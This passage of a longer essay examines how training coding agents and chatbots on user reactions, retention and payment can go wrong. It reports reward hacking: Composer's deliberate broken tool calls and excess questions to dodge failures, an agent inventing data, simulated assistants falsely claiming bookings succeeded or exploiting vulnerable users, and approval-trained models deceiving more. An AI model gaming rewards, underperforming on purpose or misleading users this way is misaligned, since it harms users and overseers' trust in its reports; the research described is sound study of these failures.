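Cursor has made public two failures from training Composer in real time on its users' responses. In both, Jackson and colleagues report, Composer raised its reward by avoiding work it would probably have got wrong. Critics of conversion signals expect a different failure, in which such training teaches an agent to hide faults.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

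Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. If the format is wrong, the editor can't carry out the request. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so an invalid call could never lead to a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded attempt, such as a broken call, counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, a real attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so on those tasks a broken call scores better on average than a real attempt. Training can make broken calls more likely without rewarding them, because making failing attempts less probable leaves more probability for everything else, including broken calls.

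Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and gets equally many of each. If it attempts everything, it completes 60% of its tasks and averages a reward of 0.2 per task. If it sends a broken call on every hard task, it completes only 45%, but its average reward rises to 0.4. If the seller also left the broken calls out of its reports, the reported success rate would rise from 60% to 90%.

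Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, learned when to show nothing through the same mechanism. Cursor deliberately set the reward for showing nothing to zero, because a programmer loses little when a suggestion doesn't appear. The loss is much greater when Composer doesn't make a change the programmer asked for.

Cursor fixed this by including broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, attempting the task is better whenever there is any chance of success. A milder penalty would only have reduced the problem. At −0.5, for example, a broken call would still score better on average than an attempt on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

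In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written.

This is harder to correct, because a question is often the right response. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up the old accounts" would rather be asked what that means than have to restore a database after a wrong guess. If Cursor scored every question as a failure, Composer would learn to make edits when it should ask first, which Cursor also wants to avoid.

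A better reward would favour questions only when they help enough to justify the burden on the user. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and asking a question subtracts k for that burden. If the question raises the chance of success from p to s, asking is worthwhile when 2s − 1 − k > 2p − 1, which simplifies to s − p > k/2. With k at 0.2, the question has to raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. Composer's reward had no such limit. Jackson and colleagues write that "the incentive never reverses", and that editing rates would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but they don't give the new formula.

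A seller that trained its agent on whether users publish their projects would face a similar decision about missing data. It might discard projects that users abandon within ten minutes, reasonably assuming that many of those users were only looking around. But if it counted longer unpublished projects as failures, the agent would get a higher reward by driving away users with difficult requests in the first ten minutes.

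### Hacks that users like

Both of Composer's hacks failed to give users what they had asked for and changed something that engineers can easily count, so they are favourable cases for Cursor's argument that real users expose cheating. But Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the excess questions, rather than user complaints.

A hack that users like would be much harder to catch. In Twiss's experiment with the missing column, GPT-5 removed the error by inventing data. Suppose 40% of programmers reply with annoyance when an agent reports that the column is missing, but only 5% do when it invents the data. If a satisfied reply scores +1 and an annoyed one −1, the honest report averages 0.2 and the invention averages 0.9. Users would keep the edit and complain less, so both user measures that Cursor published for Composer 1.5 would improve. Users might not notice the resulting wrong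 totals until a month later, long after Cursor had trained on the session.

Cursor's offline tests could catch the invented column if they included a similar task. Its engineers could also count suspicious edits, such as those that delete a test or suppress an error message. Both methods require someone to anticipate the hack. Experts could find unanticipated hacks by reviewing a random sample of the edits that users accepted. If a hack appears in 1% of accepted edits, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

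Cursor's account doesn't show whether Composer has learned any hacks of this kind. The Qwen team has some evidence that training on reactions can have the opposite effect. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team had a model judge how their coding agent behaved on SWE-bench tasks the agent failed to solve. After training on senior engineers' praise and complaints, the agent scored 26.5% higher for communication and 34.5% higher for efficiency. It made fewer pointless retries and explained more clearly what had gone wrong.

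These engineers were real users who could read the code, and the optimisation was fairly weak. The team trained on a fixed set of past sessions, so the model could not try new tricks on the engineers and have the successful ones reinforced. Cursor's cycle allows this several times a day.

GitHub keeps user reactions out of the reward for its latest inline editing model. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a language model grades the suggestions during training, and engineers use A/B tests to see what users accept, dismiss and keep. The editing model therefore can't learn directly from what pleases users, but it can still learn to exploit the grader.

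GitHub's tests also show how much reactions depend on things other than the model. With the model unchanged, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals per user by 22.4%. When a later test changed both the model and the display, dismissals per user fell by 10.1%, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Hearts as a reward

Meta has published a comparison of the same model trained with different amounts of weight on user reactions, which no coding company has done. Meta's chatbots are not coding agents, though, and many people use them for company or entertainment.

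In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) based a reward on the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a small model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart, and used its predictions to reward a larger chat model. Rewards for helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on the heart reward was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

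At each step, the training method sampled four answers, chose the one that scored highest on the relevant reward and trained the model on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Choosing the best of four answers is weak optimisation, but the effect accumulates over about 10,000 steps.

Han and colleagues then tested all three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

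The side effects grew with the weight. The model's average helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety scores also fell. The aggressive version is the one that gained 28%, and its drop in helpfulness is hard to reconcile with the statement in Han and colleagues' introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety.

The model also learned to say goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. The share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and then 2.8%. In one conversation, the aggressive version kept wishing the user a good day while the user typed gibberish.

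Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But the frequency of "bye" had already almost tripled in the moderate version, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Someone reading a few conversations with the moderate version might well have missed the change.

An app builder trained on publishing could learn something similar. Publishing also tends to come at the end, so the agent might announce that a site is ready and stop asking useful questions, such as where the repair shop's booking emails should go. Publishing is far more common than hearts, so the signal would be less noisy, but it would still have this bias.

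Using hearts as a reward also penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely give hearts to them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate. A coding agent that refuses to put a site online until its customer table is protected would probably get fewer publishes for the same reason.

For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is also helpful enough, instead of adding the two scores. A seller that combines publish rates with software tests faces the same choice. It can count a publish only when the software passes enough tests, or it can add the two scores and let a high publish rate make up for failed tests.

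### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta took a more cautious approach with the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. The goal was user engagement, but the main reward came from trained annotators who judged which of two responses was more engaging. Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples.

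Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests with real users. The largest increases were 8.8% in how many people engaged and 19.4% in how much those people engaged. The model also got better at staying in character, with instruction violations falling from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher in only 43.7%. When real users tried version 12, about as many engaged as before, but they engaged 2.9% less. The model also used far more emojis. This is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

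Meta responded by limiting how hard it optimised. It now aims for a win rate of about 60% on its reward models and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement grew again. Meta based the threshold on only a few releases, so another company would have to find its own.

Nie and colleagues also consider models of user reactions unsuitable as a direct reward, because users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The reward therefore favours long answers over questions. Composer's reward had the opposite bias. In both cases, how often the agent asked questions depended on how the company recorded those turns and had little to do with whether the questions were useful.

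Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Some uses attract more positive reactions than others, so a reward model can predict reactions well from the type of conversation alone, regardless of the answer's quality.

Whether a site gets published also depends on the type of project, not only on the agent's work. If 40% of one-page sites go online but only 10% of online shops do, a model can predict publishing fairly well by recognising one-page sites. In a laboratory, engineers can have the agent build the same site several times and reward each result relative to the others. A real customer normally sees only one result, so the seller has to use statistics to separate the agent's contribution from the project's difficulty.

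Correcting the reward may not be enough. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward model saw, so that emojis could no longer raise a response's score. After 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response had still risen from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages.

Optimising for conversation appears to have weakened some of the model's other skills. Version 7 scored 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, compared with 86.0% for the general-purpose model that Meta started from. It scored 50.5% on a set of difficult maths problems, down from 68.0%. But version 7 predates the public launch, so these losses reflect specialising in social chat more than learning from the public's reactions.

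### When the user cannot see the failure

Companies rarely publish the failures of a live product in detail, and it's hard to know which part of the training caused them. Researchers have therefore run controlled experiments with simulated users. In an early one, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. After each round they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained on those, until the ratings stopped improving.

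One of their settings resembles the app builder's situation. A user asks an assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool's output and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions the error. Training taught the assistant to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead ignored the failure and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

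In another setting, the assistant advised people with personal problems. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with such users, and scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

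Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up to three-quarters of the training data.

The simulated users' instructions made some of them reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so no simulated traveller got as far as the airport and found that there was no ticket.

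The experiment does show that a model can learn to exploit a gap between what happened and what the user sees, such as a green confirmation when no booking was made. It also suggests a risk that an agent could learn to tell from users' writing who is likely to ask about access rules, and do careful work only for them. An average publish rate would hide this behavior. Nobody appears to have tested for it in a coding agent.

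### Sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested rewards closer to commercial ones. El and Zou had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people, who read two versions of each message and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

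The optimisation was mild. Each model made one pass through messages about 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages for false or harmful content. The table gives their results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | Fault counted | Before | After |
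|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The paper's best-known figures look larger because they are relative changes, and they come from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained without text feedback and the deception figure from Llama trained with it. Without text feedback, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%.

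The sales result for Llama is also weak. GPT-4o graded the messages three times, and in two rounds the misrepresentation rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The whole 14% rise comes from the other round. The near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts was consistent across all three rounds, while disinformation in Llama's posts fell.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education and income instead of by personal biography. Training again made the models more popular. On average, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections also rose again, but disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less honest, because the effect depends on whether the audience prefers the false version.

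In one check, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the simulated audience's preferences at least partly matched those of humans. The participants had no product to examine, much like someone who publishes an app after seeing only the preview. El and Zou point out that users with outside knowledge might penalise invented claims, which would weaken the effect.

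No direct replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but related experiments have had broadly similar results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to negotiate good deals when one side knows more than the other. The trained agents bargained better and deceived more, although deception was not part of the reward and a penalty kept them close to the original model. The agents negotiated against other models.

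However, deception does not always come from training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for contracts were deceptive before they could adapt. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that those agents later rewrote their own instructions and won more contracts with deceptive strategies. Rewriting instructions is closer to tuning a harness than to training a model. In the second paper's own experiment, agents drifted towards shorter and less accurate answers, even though nobody had told them how payment worked or given them feedback. So a seller that never trains on conversion could still see some of these effects if it keeps choosing between versions by a commercial measure.

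### An experiment on code

In the closest experiment on code, by Wen and colleagues, people judged a model's programs before and after training. The reward imitated the checks a hurried person would make. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The correlation between this reward and human judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's judgments.

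The training therefore used simulated users, but the evaluators were ten students with Python experience. They had ten minutes for each program and earned more for correct answers. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

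Wen and colleagues also trained a model to pass the full set of tests, about 34 per problem. This model wrote correct programs more often, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding a check that was too shallow, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The repair shop's owner probably checks less than those students did, and her decision to publish would be a similar kind of reward. But the size of the effect may differ in her case. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult programming problems, many of which it could not solve. A model that can't solve a problem can raise its reward only by passing the easy tests. A current coding agent can build a working booking form, so building one may be the easiest way to pass the owner's check. That reasoning doesn't apply to access rules, because she doesn't check them.

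## Do retention and payment correct what earlier signals miss?

Hearts, satisfied replies and publish clicks arrive before the user has spent much time with the result. Retention and payment usually come later and require the user's time or money, so a seller might hope that they correct the mistakes in the earlier signals. Companies that run recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed or a list of videos, have been testing that idea since at least 2012.

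### From clicks to watch time to surveys

In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos purely for clicks and began ranking them for a combination of clicks and watch time. Viewers click before seeing the video, so clicks partly measure how tempting the title and picture are. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the change clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. The review grew out of a workshop with 18 people, mostly from large platforms and universities. Several participants had noticed that actions that take more effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, are more valuable for retention than quick ones.

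Watch time also fails to capture regret, because people watch things they later wish they hadn't. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they approach the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Platforms therefore started asking people about individual items. Few people answer, so a platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform told the workshop that these predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with real answers, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The survey's wording also matters. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones, and one YouTube survey used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

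Platforms also score items for quality in ways that don't depend on the viewer, for example with a classifier that detects clickbait. Using these scores usually reduces engagement, at least at first. In the cases that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the later results were the opposite of the early ones.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
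| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality scores for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

A seller who judged these changes by the early figures would have chosen wrongly each time. The cases support waiting for later figures, but they are not a random sample, because YouTube chose to publicise its two successes and the Facebook result became public through leaked documents. The review also found no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers raises retention, although several platforms said privately that at least one of their surveys was correlated with retention.

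These cases also don't show that retention tracks welfare, because they use retention and activity as the measures of success. Measuring welfare directly has proved difficult. Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being between people with and without the change. The feed may still affect well-being, because the experiments can't capture how a ranking changes what everybody else posts. But a platform can keep people coming back without learning much about whether they are better off.

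### Fewer ads after longer experiments

Google has published a case in which waiting for longer-term results changed a commercial decision. Showing more ads on a search page raises revenue in the short term, but people who keep clicking on bad ads may learn to ignore ads. Google's researchers call this ads blindness, and they call the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness.

When an ordinary A/B test shows one group more ads, that group clicks differently both because the page has more ads and because its members' habits have changed, and the test doesn't separate the two effects. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated them by adding a final stage in which both groups saw the same ads after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier.

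The researchers couldn't see the result until the first experiment ended, so they ran a second alongside it, in which a different random set of people saw the extra ads each day. On any given day, the long-term group and the one-day group saw the same ads, but only the long-term group had had months to form a habit. Comparing the two let the researchers track habits as they changed. In ten such experiments, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and settled there.

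*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, meaning how relevant the ad was and how good the page behind it was. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. Showing fewer ads won't always help, since a relevant ad can be what somebody was searching for.

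The correction worked because people found out what they had clicked on. Someone who lands on a useless page knows within seconds that the ad was bad and can use that knowledge to judge the next one. The bicycle repair shop's owner similarly learns about a lost booking when a customer complains. But she doesn't find out that strangers can read her customer table, so her retention would not reflect that flaw even after months.

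### More time on the site, barely better tweets

What people keep using can differ from what they say they want, even when they can see everything they are getting. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

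The tweets chosen by the engagement ranking scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones. Political tweets chosen by the ranking scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets, and they were much angrier. Yet Twitter's randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users clearly preferred the engagement ranking.

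In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the X feeds of 715 US users. They connect the mismatch between the feed and what users say they value to tensions within engagement.

Stated preferences are also an imperfect standard. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because users saw less from their political opponents. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one by one, unlike people scrolling a feed. The study measured a gap between stated preferences and time on the site, and time on the site was not obviously the better signal.

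### One more item

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer an explanation for such gaps that doesn't require a greedy platform. In their model, the platform tries to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Each user has an impulsive side that reaches for the next item, like someone eating crisps at a party, and another side that thinks ahead. The model treats the second side's preferences as the person's real ones.

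The thoughtful side decides whether to visit at all. During the visit, each item is worth v on average, and each takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the person still gets something out of continuing. Useful consumption therefore lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and produces a net benefit of (v − W)/(1 − q). But each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, which then moves on to the next one whatever the thoughtful side wants. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, and each wastes W. The expected benefit and length of a visit are:

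benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

A higher p makes visits longer and worse. If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, a visit contains two useful items and has a benefit of 4 before any overconsumption. The last two columns of the table apply the same formula to a population in which W, the value of time, is spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5, so people whose time is worth more stop visiting first.

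| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to a user with W = 1 | Share of people who visit | Items consumed per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 200 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 225 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 35% | 175 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 25% | 150 |

For the user with W = 1, visits are longest at p = 0.8, where the benefit reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that visits are longest at the zero-benefit point whenever the platform can change only p. If p rises any further, the user quits altogether, and a company that had seen engagement rise until then would be puzzled by the loss.

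The table also supports the case for slower signals. The share of people who visit falls from the start, because the thoughtful side decides whether to visit. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching the number of users as well as session length. Total consumption is a worse guide, since in this example it rises before it falls.

But in the model, users know accurately how much good a typical visit does them, even though they may regret an evening's scrolling. The shop owner lacks this ability. If she overestimates what her site is worth because she hasn't noticed a fault, her decision to return to the agent will reflect the overestimate.

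### Products people wish did not exist

People can deliberately return to a product, or even pay for it, even when it leaves them worse off. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments about TikTok and Instagram with US college students, whose answers had real consequences for them. By the standard economic measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms benefited the students. The estimated benefit became negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use, and many active users preferred that the platform not exist.

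Suppose a student's well-being is 0 if nobody uses the app, −5 if everybody does, and −15 if everybody does except her. She would pay up to 10 for access to avoid being left out, but she would be 5 better off if the app disappeared. Even though her payment is costly and carefully considered, it doesn't show whether the product does her any good overall.

Coding products could have a mild version of this problem. A programmer might pay for an agent mainly because her colleagues are producing more with theirs, or a shop might need online booking only because the shop across the road has it. But a booking site still takes bookings even if every competitor has one. The experiments concerned social media and college students, so they provide little more than a reason not to treat payment as proof of welfare.

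### A feed and a booking site

Recommender systems and coding agents can both become more attractive in the short term by putting less effort into something that users discover later, and a short test will then favour the wrong version. Waiting for later signals should therefore help with coding agents too, wherever the user eventually discovers the problem.

Retention and payment should, in one respect, be better signals for software than for a feed. People scroll a feed for its own sake, so no outside event proves that an evening of scrolling was a failure. The shop owner buys her site for a purpose, so if customers turn up for bookings she never received, she has evidence of failure that doesn't depend on her mood and a good reason to complain or leave. Impulse is probably a smaller problem too, although some people surely do ask an agent for changes on impulse.

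Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the version with the most engagement is not the best one for users, then either it is harder to stop using than the best version, or it holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. Similarly, a coding agent that needs eight attempts to repair a form raises activity figures as much as one that helps with eight different things.

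But retention is harder to interpret for software than for a feed. A satisfied owner may leave because her site is finished. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform, such as opening an app today, but an owner whose site is already online can stay subscribed through automatic renewal without making any such choice.

### The cost of leaving

App builders often host the software they build, along with its database and login system. In *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention in vibe coding*, an unnamed former Replit leader told Asplund that when customers used Replit's cloud storage or login, "it became super sticky and difficult to leave". Replit's earlier users, many of them programmers, could move a finished app to a cheaper host, but most of its newer customers cannot because they would not know how to set up a server.

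Hosting also spares the shop owner from running a server, so some customers who stay because of it are getting good value. Retention counts them together with customers who stay because leaving is hard. When asked what best predicted whether customers would stay, the former leader named deployments, usage and storage, and explained that storing something on the platform made it hard to leave. Those measures can predict retention without showing how many of the customers who stay are happy.

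A builder can raise retention by becoming harder to leave, without making any customer happier. For example, if half of its 100 customers are satisfied, and 90% of the satisfied customers and 40% of the dissatisfied ones stay for six months, retention is 65%. If leaving becomes difficult enough that 80% of the dissatisfied customers stay, retention rises to 85%, but the satisfied share of the remaining customers falls from 69% to 53%.

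Lock-in also makes retention less useful for choosing between versions of the agent. If a better version turned ten of the 50 dissatisfied customers into satisfied ones, retention would rise by five percentage points at the first builder but only one point at the second. The first builder would need about 1,400 customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and the second would need about 19,500. A seller with strong lock-in could easily discard the better version because the test found no clear difference in retention.

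A customer's choice of builder for her next project is better evidence of her opinion than her renewal is. Starting a new project elsewhere is much easier than moving a live site with a year of bookings in it, so if she picks the same builder again, she probably thinks well of it. This measure still leaves out people who need only one site, and some customers will return just because they already know the product.

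Payment also has a timing problem. According to Asplund's interviewee, the people most likely to upgrade at Replit were those who had built something meaningful and wanted to deploy it. The interviewee regarded this as a proxy for value, and it is reasonable evidence that the user expected the app to be useful. But the user made that first payment at about the moment of publishing, before customers had used the site. It cost the user more than a publish click but gave Replit little information about what happened afterwards. Only later payments can provide that information, and lock-in distorts them.

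### Paying for failed fixes

Many coding products, including Lovable and Replit Agent, charge by use, so a failed fix can lead to a payment that the seller counts as success. If each request costs one credit, five failed attempts to fix a booking form use up a free Lovable user's daily allowance. She may then upgrade because she finds the agent useful, or because her site is still broken and she wants to open for business tomorrow.

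Sellers don't appear to publish how much of their revenue comes from repeated repairs, so the size of the effect is unknown. They have a reason to avoid such repairs, because frustrated users may leave. Verbeek found that users who get stuck early are four times more likely to leave Lovable, and Asplund's interviewee said that people who never reached a working result were "way less likely to stick around". How far this protects users depends on how readily they leave and how much a lasting customer is worth to the seller.

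A small model makes the condition exact. Let s be the chance that one attempt fixes the problem, and g the chance that the user gives up and leaves after a failed attempt. The seller makes a profit of m on each attempt, and a further L from each customer whose problem it eventually solves. Each attempt ends the episode with probability s + g − sg, so the average number of attempts is one divided by that. The seller's expected profit per problem is

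(m + sL) / (s + g − sg)

A better agent (higher s) raises this profit only if gL > (1 − g)m. If 10% of users leave after each failure, the later profit from a customer whose problem is solved must be more than nine times the profit on one attempt. If lock-in reduces that share to 2%, the multiple must exceed 49.

Suppose a seller earns $0.50 in profit per attempt and $20 from each customer who stays. If 10% of users leave after each failure, raising the agent's success rate from 50% to 80% increases expected profit from $19.09 to $20.12 per problem. If 2% leave, it reduces profit slightly, from $20.59 to $20.52. So the seller's long-term interest either matches the user's or is close to neutral. But if the seller counts only the profit from attempts, the worse agent earns $0.91 per problem and the better one $0.61, even when 10% of users leave after each failure. A seller who relied on an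 A/B test of a week's spending would therefore choose the worse agent, even without intending to overcharge.

The incentive reverses while the user is within a prepaid allowance. Each extra attempt then uses the seller's computing power and brings in no revenue, which makes m negative and a first-time fix always more profitable. Refunding credits for failed fixes would have a similar effect if the seller could tell which fixes had failed, but a user who accepts a repair that only hides the fault would never ask for a refund.

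### Faster at first, more complex later

Programmers can inspect their code and change tools fairly easily, so retention and payment should work best as signals for them. But even for programmers, some drawbacks of using an agent may appear after the benefits. In *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) followed just over 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They identified adopters from Cursor's configuration files, which some developers save with their code.

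A project may adopt a new tool just as it is starting to grow quickly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. He and colleagues therefore matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that showed no sign of using Cursor but were similar in programming language, age and activity, including the month-by-month trend over the previous half-year. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the adopters changed with how much the other projects changed over the same months.

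Their version of the method fits a statistical model only to data from projects that never adopted Cursor and from adopters before they adopted it. The model then predicts what each adopter's outcome would have been without Cursor, given the project's usual level, the events of that month, and measures such as its size and number of contributors. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual outcome and the prediction. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

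| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines of code added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Duplicated code | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

The average for lines added hides the timing. Projects added three to five times as much code in the first month, and the gain had disappeared after two months. The rises in warnings and complexity persisted. The complexity score estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow. (The paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at 25%, which doesn't match the 42% in its results.)

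Codebase growth explains much of the increase in warnings. When the researchers accounted for size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, but it still raised complexity by about 9% in the November 2025 version of the study. They also found that more warnings and greater complexity slowed later work. However, they estimated that complexity would have had to grow more than threefold to cancel out Cursor's speed gain, so it can't fully explain why the gain vanished. They think some developers may have become frustrated and stopped using the tool, but they can't confirm this with their data.

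If that guess is right, retention would have reflected the disappointment, but only if measured after the initial enthusiasm had faded. A seller who measured retention at 30 days would have done so when these projects were at their most productive, which is also when a monthly subscriber would have faced the first renewal.

The study has important limits. A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, not that the whole team kept using it, and some of the comparison projects surely used other AI tools. Matching can't rule out every hidden difference between the groups. The data end in August 2025, and agents have improved greatly since, so the effects could be smaller now. Complexity may also matter less if agents rather than people maintain the code, although most models in the original ViBench study did worse when extending apps they had written.

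Complex code could even raise retention, because a programmer who can no longer follow her own codebase has more reason to keep paying for the agent that wrote it. The seller would record her as a loyal customer. If she cancels, the seller records the lost subscription but not the work she and her colleagues still have to do to maintain the code.

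## What A/B tests can and cannot show

Sellers usually run an A/B test to find out whether a change to an agent raised publishing, retention or payment. Each user gets only one version, so nobody can observe the effect on a single person. That effect is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is what the user would do with the new version and Y(0) is what she would do with the old one. Because users are assigned to versions at random, the difference between the two groups' averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, meaning that estimates from many repeated tests would centre on the true value.

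This holds for any outcome the seller records, from renewals to clicks on a logo. But randomisation does not help the seller choose an outcome that matters.

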